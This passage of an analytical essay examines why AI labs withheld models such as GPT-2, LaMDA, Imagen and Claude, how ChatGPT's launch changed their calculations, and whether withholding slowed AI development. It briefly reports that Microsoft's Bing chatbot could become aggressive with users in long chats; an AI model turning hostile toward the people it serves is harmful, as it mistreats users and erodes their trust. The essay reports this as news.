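The way the two companies presented their models probably explains some of the difference. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, for whom made-up references are harmful. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as an experimental chatbot that could discuss anything, so a user who got a bad answer about physics could still enjoy a poem. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse many requests. Meta was a large company with many critics, while most people had no opinion of OpenAI. Two launches are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

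The failure of Meta's Galactica demo weakens the argument that by late 2022 any company could have released an unreliable model without much trouble. Google executives who watched the demo fail had new evidence for keeping LaMDA private.

### The first four months

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, ten times the highest guess in the betting pool. Fedus said the launch meeting took place in a small room and that the team realised only the next day how big the launch was. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) quotes another team member, Christina Kim, recalling that the screens monitoring the service were "always red". Visitors were often told that ChatGPT was at capacity. The launch coincided with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where ChatGPT soon became the main topic of conversation.

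By January 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million users, according to outside estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). That would have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. The figure is less certain than the first million because it did not come from OpenAI. Two years after the launch, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users.

Microsoft, which had already invested in OpenAI, agreed to a further $10 billion deal and began building the technology into its Office software and Bing search engine. ChatGPT's success may not have started those negotiations. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports that Musk testified he had asked Altman about a $10 billion investment by Microsoft in late 2022. But the chatbot gave Microsoft an obvious product to build and a reason to build it quickly.

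Google managers declared a "code red" in December, The New York Times reported that month. On 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, and Google demonstrated Bard in Paris on 8 February. Google told Fox Business that it often reconsiders its conditions for releasing products. It said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

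Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president for search, said employees had been demonstrating search products with generated answers inside the company since early 2022. Google also said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, so it may have been more willing to release the 2023 version on its merits. Pichai told staff in an email that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market. But Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, so the timing was probably a response to Microsoft rather than the result of LaMDA becoming good enough that week.

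Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both made factual errors in their February previews. In an advertisement, Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day of Google's Paris event. Some users had disturbing conversations with Bing, which could become aggressive in long chats.

Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running, although it had shut down Tay. It called the new Bing a work in progress and limited the length of conversations. Google also went ahead with Bard, opening it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after Anthropic launched Claude.

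### How one launch changed the choice for other labs

TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, a column published within days of ChatGPT's launch, predicted much of Google's response. It argued that Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA private would weaken, because ChatGPT would take criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. It also argued that Google risked losing the market if it waited until it knew how to make money from a chatbot. Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google had fired over his claims about LaMDA, told the columnist that Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if a rival became a real threat.

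A company might change its decision about launching a chatbot without becoming any less cautious. Suppose its executives think the chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of earning $10 billion, and that its mistakes will cost $2 billion in lost trust. Launching would lose $1 billion on average, so they wait. Then a rival's chatbot attracts 100 million people. The executives now put the chance of success at one in two, and expect mistakes to cost only $1 billion because people have got used to them. Launching the same chatbot would now gain $4 billion on average.

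These numbers are invented, and they don't include what a company lost by waiting. Before ChatGPT, a company could probably have waited a year without the market changing much. After the launch, every month a rival delayed gave OpenAI more users, feedback and money for training. Google's existing business was also at risk, because Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into a competing search engine.

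There is very good evidence that ChatGPT revealed demand. Shazeer and De Freitas had told colleagues at Google years earlier that chatbots would change how people searched the internet, but they could not prove it without a public trial. Even OpenAI's staff were astonished by how quickly ChatGPT spread, and Leike told Heaven that they still did not understand why it had.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT reduced the damage that mistakes could do to a company. If the public had become more forgiving, Bard's error about a telescope should not have mattered so much. Investors may have been reacting to the threat from Microsoft as well as to the error. But Agarwal said at the time that a single wrong fact became "such a big issue" for Google and Microsoft because people expect search engines to be right. People had become used to mistakes from a playful experiment, but they judged a search company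 more harshly.

This suggests that Google changed its mind more because waiting would leave chatbots to OpenAI and Microsoft than because the public was tolerant. It released Bard after an embarrassment of exactly the kind its executives had feared, and it was willing to put up with more because falling behind now seemed the greater danger.

Anthropic, by contrast, had no search business to protect, and few people outside the industry had heard of it. Anthropic says it held Claude back to avoid starting a race. If so, a popular chatbot from any other company would have removed that reason.

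### Whether restraint was already failing

Some of what happened in early 2023 might have happened without ChatGPT. Throughout 2022, developers had found it harder to keep capable models from the public. Meta and the BigScience community had trained language models about as large as GPT-3 and let other people download them. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights in August, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E 2 in September. Shazeer and De Freitas had left Google and were offering chatbots to the public through their start-up.

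These events probably contributed to ChatGPT's launch. Forbes named Stable Diffusion's popularity among the circumstances in which OpenAI revived its chatbot, and Altman's October email shows he was worried about what Stability AI would release next. If so, OpenAI's restraint had already been weakening for months, and the rumour about Anthropic at most sped up the launch.

But Google's behaviour before December is hard to explain this way. Its executives knew that others could build large language models, and they saw two of LaMDA's creators launch a competing product, but they did not respond by opening LaMDA to everyone. They did not open Imagen to the public that autumn either, although anyone could by then download a rival image generator. Google changed course after tens of millions of people had started using a competitor's chatbot.

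Open models and new start-ups seem to have put pressure on OpenAI, which had no large existing business and needed people to use its models. Google had been able to ignore the open models because they did not threaten its search engine, but it came under pressure once ChatGPT launched.

A similar surge of public interest would probably have come within a year even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The company was preparing GPT-4 for release and expected it to attract wide attention. Character Technologies might also have found a larger audience. But a better model alone would not have been enough, since GPT-3.5 had been available for most of 2022 without attracting much public attention. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, Google and Anthropic might have kept their chatbots private for longer.

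Labs continued to withhold models after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for about seven months after training it, including more than three months after ChatGPT came out. But it was no longer the case that several companies had a working chatbot and none offered it freely to the public.

The labs also became more secretive about their research. In February 2023, according to a Washington Post report that May, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that the company would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Google had published the methods behind LaMDA and Imagen while keeping the models from the public, but by the spring of 2023 both companies were offering the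 public their chatbots and withholding more of their methods.

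## Whether the labs were ahead, and whether safety was the reason

By the spring of 2023, Google and Anthropic had both released chatbots that they had kept private for months or years. People who describe this, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, as restraint while ahead are claiming both that the labs led their rivals and that they waited because of safety. Either claim could be true without the other, since a lab could have been careful with a model that its rivals could already match, or been far ahead and waited for reasons unrelated to safety.

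### Three kinds of lead

A lab can be ahead because its model is better than anyone else's, because rivals would need a long time to match it, or because the model is closer to something the public could use. A lab can have one of these advantages without the others.

OpenAI had a large lead in quality with GPT-2, but within about six months two master's students built a model that matched it on most standard tests. OpenAI also did not have a product, because people usually had to try GPT-2 several times to get a good result.

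In May 2022 Google's Imagen was a better image model than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, at least on Google's own tests, but OpenAI was already letting people from a waiting list use its model. Google could not easily have done the same with Imagen, because it didn't trust the pictures it had trained the model on.

A lab also has trouble knowing whether it is ahead. It can compare its private model with other labs' public models, but not with their private ones. If three labs each withhold a model better than any public one, all three may believe they lead. This may well have happened in the autumn of 2022, when Google had LaMDA, Anthropic had Claude, and OpenAI had an unreleased chatbot and GPT-4, which it had finished training in August.

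### How long the public waited for something comparable

| Model | Withheld from | Comparable public model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | About 6 months |
| GPT-3, weights only | May 2020 | OPT-175B and BLOOM, 2022 | About 2 years |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 18 months |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022, or IF, April 2023 | 3 or 11 months |
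| Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 3 to 8 months |

These intervals end when somebody published a comparable model, though a rival may have been able to build one earlier. If rivals also kept their models private, the intervals make the lead look longer than it was. But most of the intervals start when the lab announced its model, some time after training ended, which makes the lead look shorter.

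GPT-2 shows how much private models can affect an estimate of a lab's lead. By August 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline from that month, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2. The same post said that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, so NVIDIA must have been keeping its model private. A larger model isn't necessarily better, but a company that could train one that size could presumably have matched GPT-2 earlier if it had wanted to. More than five other groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI's lead over the most capable of these organizations was probably a good deal shorter than six months.

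GPT-3's two-year lead, which looks like the longest, applies only to the weights, because approved developers could use the model through OpenAI's API within weeks of the paper. The later models were also comparable mainly in size, which is a rough guide to quality.

The 18-month figure for LaMDA is close to a guess. Google did not publish test results until its January 2022 paper, and the model described there may have been better than the one Pichai had shown on stage eight months earlier. Counting from the paper gives about ten months. Nobody has publicly tested the LaMDA of that period against ChatGPT, and the developers' own scores aren't comparable because Google and OpenAI asked different people to judge different things. Testing Bard would not settle the question either, because Google had kept improving LaMDA. Training LaMDA took only slightly more computation than training GPT-3,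 which OpenAI had finished by May 2020, so OpenAI could probably have built a chatbot on that scale well before it did.

How long it took for the public to get a model comparable to Imagen depends on what counts as comparable. DALL·E 2 came out a month before Imagen, so Google was never first, though its model scored better. Stable Diffusion gave the public a capable image generator three months after Imagen. But Google's judges had preferred Imagen to an earlier model of Stable Diffusion's type, so IF, which copied Imagen's design and appeared eleven months after it, may be a closer match.

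Anthropic published no scores for Claude in 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT was comparable to it. Anthropic implied in March 2023 that Claude was still somewhat better than any public model. If it was, the interval in the table is too short. But Anthropic may have had no lead over OpenAI's private models, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around the time Amodei, according to TIME, decided to keep Claude private.

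That doubt matters less to Amodei's argument than it might seem, because he was worried about surprising the public, which only required Claude to be better than what the public already had. Anyone arguing that Anthropic gave up first place in the industry needs to show that it held first place, and no published evidence shows this.

All of these labs were ahead of the public when they withheld their models. It is much harder to show that they were ahead of one another, and the gaps that can be estimated look like months rather than years.

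### Costly signals

A lab that says it waited for safety may be telling the truth, but it could say the same if it had waited for another reason. The standard answer to this problem in economics and international relations is to look for a costly signal, an act whose drawbacks would deter someone who did not mean it.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which they wrote in October 2023 for CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. They wrote mainly for governments that need to judge the intentions of other governments and of companies. Two of their case studies concern military AI and American statements about democratic values, and the remaining one concerns companies that release language models. They distinguish four ways to make a signal costly:

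- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a company's promise to test its models.
- Sunk costs are costs the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a country agrees to let inspectors keep checking its AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time. Investing in models that are easier to interpret is an example.

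A delay is stronger evidence that a lab cares about safety when an indifferent lab would have been less likely to delay. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or indifferent to safety. Suppose also that a careful lab would hold back a finished and profitable chatbot nine times in ten, and an indifferent lab one time in ten. If the lab waits, the outsider should become 90% confident that it is careful. But if the chatbot isn't finished, an indifferent lab would also wait, perhaps eight times in ten, because a launch would only embarrass it. The same delay should then raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to just 53%.

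### What *Decoding Intentions* said about Claude and ChatGPT

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two companies' attempts to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them, while Anthropic had delayed Claude. The three writers thought Anthropic's signal had worked better, partly because ChatGPT's launch had undercut OpenAI's. They wrote that by waiting for another company to release something similar, Anthropic showed that it did not want to set off the "frantic corner-cutting" that seemed to follow ChatGPT's launch. They classed the revenue Anthropic had given up as an installment cost, and said the company's aim was to promote better norms in the industry, not to win a larger share of the market later.

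Anthropic kept the delay quiet, which weakens this reading, because a secret delay can't promote norms. The delay could only become a signal once Anthropic disclosed it in March 2023, when it was about to launch Claude.

A sacrifice that a company reveals afterwards can still be evidence about its character if outsiders can confirm that the company made it. They can't confirm it here, because they don't know whether Claude was ready for customers in August 2022. If it wasn't, the delay is like that of the unfinished chatbot in the example above, and outsiders should learn very little from it.

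Anthropic had also not promised to withhold Claude, so it could have launched it at any time without breaking its word. It would have bound itself if it had announced in 2022 that it would not be the first company to offer a powerful chatbot to the public.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges some of these difficulties, noting that people sometimes send signals unintentionally and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. Amodei does not seem to have claimed that he delayed Claude to send a message. It may be more accurate to say that he made a decision, for whatever reason, and that other people later read it as a signal.

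### The dispute with Sam Altman

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper publicly praised a competitor at the company's expense. Altman confronted her about it. She defended the paper, but later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might read it. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who later voted with her to dismiss Altman, recalled in a deposition that he had thought the paper was a strange thing for her to publish.

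Altman then began talking to other directors individually about replacing Toner. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which summarises a report in The New Yorker, the directors compared accounts and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. The board fired him in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

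Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors after the paper appeared in order to push her out, but also that the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the board fired Altman over a few pages about Claude. In her testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Toner said that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

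The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, thought the paper was only a pretext for Altman to remove Toner. Gwern believed her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board and let him appoint directors who agreed with him. This is a theory about Altman's motives, but it fits reports that the directors had been unable to agree on new members.

The dispute suggests that by October 2023 companies cared about having a reputation for restraint, though it doesn't show whether the paper was right about Anthropic. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. He didn't mention the delay to Claude, but a company that hopes to hire people like him benefits from being known for caution. If that reputation helped Anthropic recover part of what it lost by waiting, the delay looks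 more like a reducible cost than the installment cost the paper described.

### Four tests of motive

Outsiders cannot observe a lab's motives, so the best they can do is ask what the lab would have done if safety were its real reason, and check whether it did that. The table applies four such tests.

| Model | Did the lab give its reason at the time? | Who bore the cost? | How did the lab use the time? | What did it do after a rival's release? |
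|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Mostly outside researchers and developers | Studied misuse and detection | Published the full model two to three months later |
| LaMDA | Only for Meena, its predecessor | Google, and the researchers it kept out | Made replies safer and more accurate | Announced Bard about ten weeks later |
| Imagen | Yes | Mostly people who wanted to use it | Promised to explore outside audits | Kept it from the public that autumn |
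| Claude | No | Anthropic | Did safety research and testing, by its own account | Began a limited release within about two months |

A reason that a lab gives when it withholds a model may be insincere, but the lab can't have invented it to suit later events. By this test OpenAI's explanation is strong, because OpenAI described its worries on the day it announced GPT-2 and admitted that it might be wrong. Google explained its decision about Imagen in the paper itself. The evidence on LaMDA is more mixed. Google cited safety and bias when it withheld LaMDA's predecessor, Meena, in 2020, but after ChatGPT came out, executives talked to staff about reputation. They may have been worried about both all along, in which case the public explanation was true but incomplete. Anthropic's explanation is the weakest by this test, because Anthropic first explained the delay publicly six days before it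 launched Claude.

The loss that matters here is the one a lab expected when it decided to wait. Google turned out to have given up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, but its executives did not know that in 2021 and may well have thought that waiting protected the company's search business. OpenAI gave up very little by delaying GPT-2, since it had nothing to sell, and the attention the delay drew probably helped it.

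Anthropic's supposed sacrifice of billions of dollars would be much weaker evidence of concern for safety if the company had expected to lose only a few million. Before ChatGPT's success, even OpenAI's staff expected only modest interest in a chatbot. Perrigo reports, however, that Amodei knew a launch could make Anthropic rich and famous. He may have foreseen what people at OpenAI did not, or later accounts may have exaggerated the stakes.

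Labs did some safety work during every delay, but much of it would have appealed to any company that wanted a better product. Google trained LaMDA to avoid offensive replies and check its facts, and customers want both. Anthropic's Constitutional AI makes a chatbot less harmful and also saves the company money. This work was useful for safety, but it is weak evidence of why the labs were waiting.

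OpenAI's work on GPT-2 is better evidence, because so little of it could have improved the model. The work included training GPT-2 on jihadist propaganda and building a detector for its output, neither of which makes a text generator more attractive. OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups, on questions that scientists should ask before they publish. Solaiman and colleagues reported that some members were already trying out processes based on this work, and that the software company Salesforce had done so when it decided to publish its own large language model, CTRL.

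They also published findings that weakened the case for their original decision. After monitoring forums for months, they wrote that threats from less skilled attackers "are not as immediate as we previously thought". A lab that was only pretending to worry about misuse would have had little reason to check whether the worry was justified, and less reason to report that it had been too pessimistic.

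### When a rival has already released a model

How a lab should respond to a rival's release depends on the danger it feared. If it feared that strangers would misuse a new capability, withholding its own model protects people much less once those strangers can get the capability elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues argued along these lines in November 2019 that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the rest. A lab that feared starting a race can also stop waiting once someone else has started it. OpenAI's publication of GPT-2 and Anthropic's launch of Claude were therefore consistent with what the two labs had said.

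A rival's launch doesn't make a lab's own chatbot any less likely to mislead or insult its users. Google had cited this kind of risk as a reason for withholding Meena, yet it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google had improved the model by then and presented Bard as an experiment, so the decision wasn't necessarily reckless. Still, Google's decision to keep LaMDA private through 2022 evidently depended on more than how safe LaMDA was.

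Google, by contrast, kept Imagen from the public in the autumn of 2022, even though anyone could download Stable Diffusion. We would expect this if biased pictures were the real obstacle to release, but also if Google saw no commercial danger in a rival image generator.

### Behaviour that several motives explain

Most of what the labs did fits more than one motive, so the fact that they waited doesn't show why. A company that cared only about its reputation would have kept an error-prone chatbot from the public, tested it for offensive replies and released it once a competitor had drawn most of the criticism. A company that cared only about its existing revenue might have done the same. A company trying to protect its users might have too, but it would have released the chatbot later.

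OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights is just as ambiguous, since it served both safety and revenue.

Google published detailed instructions for building chatbots but withheld its own models. This is consistent with Google not wanting to be responsible for what its models did, whether because it cared about the people they might hurt or because it feared bad publicity. If it had thought chatbots were dangerous in anyone's hands, or had mainly wanted to stop competitors from catching up, it would not have published the instructions. Its researchers' wish to publish probably played a part too.

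Google's refusal to let outside researchers use the chatbot that became LaMDA is hard to explain by safety alone, because the researchers could have helped find dangerous failures. They might also have published what they found, which would have concerned an executive worried about embarrassment. This doesn't prove that Google's stated concern for safety was false.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude reveals much about its motives only if Claude was ready to launch in the summer of 2022, and nobody outside the company has shown that it was. If it was ready, this would be the most informative case, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to launch and a safety reason to wait. The evidence of a safety motive is much better for GPT-2, but OpenAI had hardly anything to lose by waiting.

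## Whether withholding models slowed AI development

A lab's motives don't settle what its delay achieved. A company that waited only to protect its reputation could still have slowed everyone down, and one that waited out of real concern could have changed nothing. For withholding to have slowed AI development, four things need to be true:

- Rivals would have learned something useful from the release.
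- They would not soon have learned it some other way.
- The lab that withheld the model was not advancing just as fast in private.
- Developers did not make up the lost time later.

Each of these can be partly true. If a release would have taught rivals a great deal, but they would have worked it out themselves within a month, withholding it delayed them by a month at most.

### What rivals learn from a release

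The best evidence concerns GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written by Ben Cottier for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, and consulted about 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3. For most quantities, he could give only a best guess and a range he was 90% confident contained the right answer.

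OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Two years later, Meta let approved researchers download OPT-175B, which it had built to replicate GPT-3. Cottier counted nine other models of the same kind that existed by then. Their developers had built them without GPT-3's weights and had not made their own weights widely available.

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, but Cottier thinks they had not known how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve as they grow. OpenAI revealed both by publishing the paper, whether or not it released the weights. He doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to the two companies.

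Smaller groups faced different obstacles, mainly the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 and ended up with a model about a ninth of the size. It took many of its training settings from OpenAI's paper, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month (range zero to three months). He thinks the lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but Meta by only about two weeks.

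Cottier also ranked the factors that made it easier or more tempting to build a model like GPT-3. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities came first, followed by donated computing time and free software for training large models.

That publicity came from developers' demonstrations, not from the paper. OpenAI had written the paper to avoid hype and published it without the usual blog post, and for six weeks online searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their later peak. Then developers with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, including some of GPT-3 writing code, and searches peaked in the third week of July 2020. OpenAI still had the weights to itself, but people could see what the model did. Cottier says he does not know how much this excitement affected decisions at the leading labs.

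A lab that publishes its methods and lets people show what its model can do has told its strongest rivals most of what they need. Keeping the weights private mainly holds back groups that can't afford to train their own model, and those groups were not leading AI development.

### How soon rivals would have managed alone

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on scaling laws, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later. His range is one to 18 months.

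He started by asking when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3. He made three estimates. The average growth in computing used to train models suggested June 2022, about 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. The most expensive models of each period suggested July 2020, only two months after. A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

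0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then cut the figure to six months. One reason was that Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had told him GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Another was that the leading labs had been taking more interest in language models since 2018.

The result depends heavily on these choices. With equal weights, the three estimates would have averaged 13 months, and someone less persuaded by Turc might not have lowered the figure. Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, again with a range of one to 18. He used the same judgement for both estimates, so the second is not independent support for the first.

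Some evidence suggests that the delay was months rather than years. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had begun building larger language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. However, nobody announced a comparable model until a year after GPT-3. A lab that was about to finish one in May 2020 would probably have announced it sooner.

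These are one researcher's judgements. Cottier warns that many of his figures are highly uncertain, often with a range whose top is about ten times its bottom. He also generalised from a few similar cases, and many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. His estimate of how far rivals were behind GPT-3 ranges from one month to 18. If they were a month behind, OpenAI could have kept GPT-3 completely secret and hardly delayed anyone, but if they were 18 months behind, publishing the paper was one of the most consequential things OpenAI did in this period.

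### The most a delay could have gained

Rivals get a piece of knowledge when the lab releases it or when they find it out elsewhere, whichever comes first. If the lab withholds it for *w* months, and rivals would need *d* months to find it out elsewhere, then withholding delays them by at most the smaller of *w* and *d*. This limit is a simple calculation and does not come from Cottier.

Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months sooner, around January 2020. He estimates that rivals working independently would have needed six months from May, or about ten months from January. The paper came out before then, so rivals lost four months at most. If OpenAI had never published it, the limit would have been about ten months, or anywhere from five to 22 using the ends of his range.

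OpenAI described GPT-2's method on the day it announced the model, so withholding the model did not delay rivals in learning how it worked. People who wanted a trained model of the same size had to wait about six months, until two Brown University students published their replication.

| What the lab withheld | For how long | When others got it elsewhere | Most it could delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
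| GPT-2's method | Not withheld | Not applicable | No delay |
| GPT-2's largest trained model | 9 months | After 6 months, from OpenGPT-2 | 6 months |
| GPT-3's paper | About 4 months | After about 10 months, by Cottier's estimate | About 4 months |
| Claude, as proof that people want chatbots | About 6 months | After 3 months, from ChatGPT | 3 months |
| LaMDA, as proof that people want chatbots | 22 months | After 18 months, from ChatGPT | 18 months |

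The largest figure, for LaMDA, is also the least certain. It assumes that Google could have launched LaMDA in May 2021 and that the public would have taken to it as it did to ChatGPT, and both assumptions may be wrong. Still, the figure suggests that withholding could have mattered most by leaving public demand untested. Rivals could study Google's methods because Google published them, but nobody knew how many people would want a good chatbot until somebody offered the public one. Google may have delayed a race by keeping LaMDA private, but it did not claim to be doing so, and its reasons were largely different.

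Like GPT-3's paper, Gopher's appeared late. DeepMind trained the model in November and December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021. Cottier estimates that it could have been ready nine months sooner. He thinks OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed partly because they did not want many people to have access to such a powerful model yet. Irving had told him that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of something that could do harm. Cottier extrapolated from this, assuming that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

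A senior member of OpenAI told another researcher that the company had deliberately held back the GPT-3 paper. This person did not think a delay of a few months really counted, and described the strain of waiting while another lab might publish first. A lab that keeps its results secret risks losing credit for them, which limits how long its researchers will tolerate secrecy.

Cottier believes both delays slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much. Gopher's delay probably mattered less than GPT-3's, although it was more than twice as long. Other labs already knew from GPT-3 that larger models worked, and several published their own while DeepMind was withholding Gopher. They still lacked what DeepMind had learned about training an even larger model.

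### What the labs did in the meantime

A lab that withholds a model may slow its rivals but still reach the next advance on schedule, in private.

OpenAI kept developing models while withholding them. Cottier's best guess, in which he has little confidence, is that it finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, a month before it published the largest GPT-2. If he is right, OpenAI was still demonstrating a cautious release when it already had a model more than a hundred times as large. It was similarly ahead of its public releases in 2022. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 that August, three months before it released ChatGPT.

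Google went from Meena to LaMDA, a model about 50 times as large, without releasing either. Anthropic planned from the start to keep training more capable models while it withheld Claude. Withholding a model does not seem to have delayed any of the three companies in training its next one.

Withholding can still slow the leader indirectly. A lab with no product learns nothing from customers and earns no money from them, so it may take longer to afford its next model. The lost revenue would have affected a start-up like Anthropic more than Google, which could pay for its research out of search advertising.

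A leading lab can also advance faster by using what the developers behind it share. Cottier lists this among the main effects of diffusion, the spread of AI know-how from one developer to others. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which researchers at Google had invented and published. If Google had kept that idea to itself in 2017, it might have delayed OpenAI by far more than it did by withholding LaMDA. In February 2023, Google told its researchers to publish less freely, which could slow the whole field in a way that keeping a chatbot private does not.

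### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to work out whether a longer delay would slow its rivals. It worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that a launch could intensify a race, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives this as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

OpenAI recruited people who had done well in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity or commercialisation of GPT-4 might affect measurable signs of acceleration in AI development. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

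OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. It did not publish how large a reduction the forecasters expected, so outsiders cannot tell whether waiting was expected to slow AI development by a few days or most of a year. OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental, and nobody can check the forecasts against what would have happened if it had released GPT-4 that September instead.

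OpenAI was also less confident in quiet launches than its forecasters were. It wrote that recent experience had shown the limits of this approach, especially when people can easily use a new capability. It didn't name a product, but ChatGPT fits the description, since OpenAI had presented it as a modest research preview. GPT-3's history also suggests that quiet launches have limits, because its dull paper stopped mattering once people could post demonstrations.

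OpenAI studied how GPT-4 might affect relations between countries and concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products abroad. American labs could not prevent that kind of acceleration by agreeing among themselves to wait.

### Whether the lost time comes back

Even if a delay slows every developer, the slowdown may be temporary. Once the public and investors see what AI can do, they may spend so much that the field catches up to where it would have been without the delay. Amodei had something like this in mind when he called the gap before ChatGPT a one-time overhang.

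In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano used the idea to defend his own work. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, and critics said this had hastened dangerous AI by making chatbots more useful. He replied that avoiding the method would have left people underestimating AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first but more sudden once they realised their mistake. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

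The catching up could happen in two ways. When more people start looking for improvements, they can quickly make the easiest ones that remain. Spending can also grow faster from a low starting point. A lab that has spent $10 million on training can increase that a hundredfold if investors suddenly become enthusiastic, but one that has already spent $10 billion can't. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano gives the example of labs buying every available AI chip, which would give them an immediate boost but leave them waiting for manufacturers to make more chips before the next one.

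Starting late can be much cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later, partly because Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient. A rival that falls two years behind can repeat the work it missed in less than two years.

In the later post, Christiano roughly estimated this effect for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. He guessed that if improving these agents sped up AI progress by one day now, it would slow progress by half a day later. He thought any slowdown from zero to 0.9 of a day was plausible, and that the argument applied to some extent to most investment in AI in 2023.

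If the same is true in reverse, a 100-day delay leaves a lasting delay of 50 days. His range would put the lasting delay between 10 and 100 days.

Christiano also thought that later days were worth more, because once AI systems are powerful, researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly and governments have a reason to act. He guessed that an extra day then would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. At that rate, a delay that gains 100 early days but loses 50 later ones gains nothing overall. He still thought speeding up AI was harmful, but much less so than people who ignored the overhang believed.

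The time the labs gained by withholding models from 2019 to 2022 came early. In 2019 few people were working on the safety of language models, and nobody had a very dangerous one to study, so a few months' delay was worth little unless somebody made good use of it. OpenAI and its partners used some of GPT-2's nine-month delay to study misuse and detection. Most people made no use of the months when Claude was private, because they did not know it existed.

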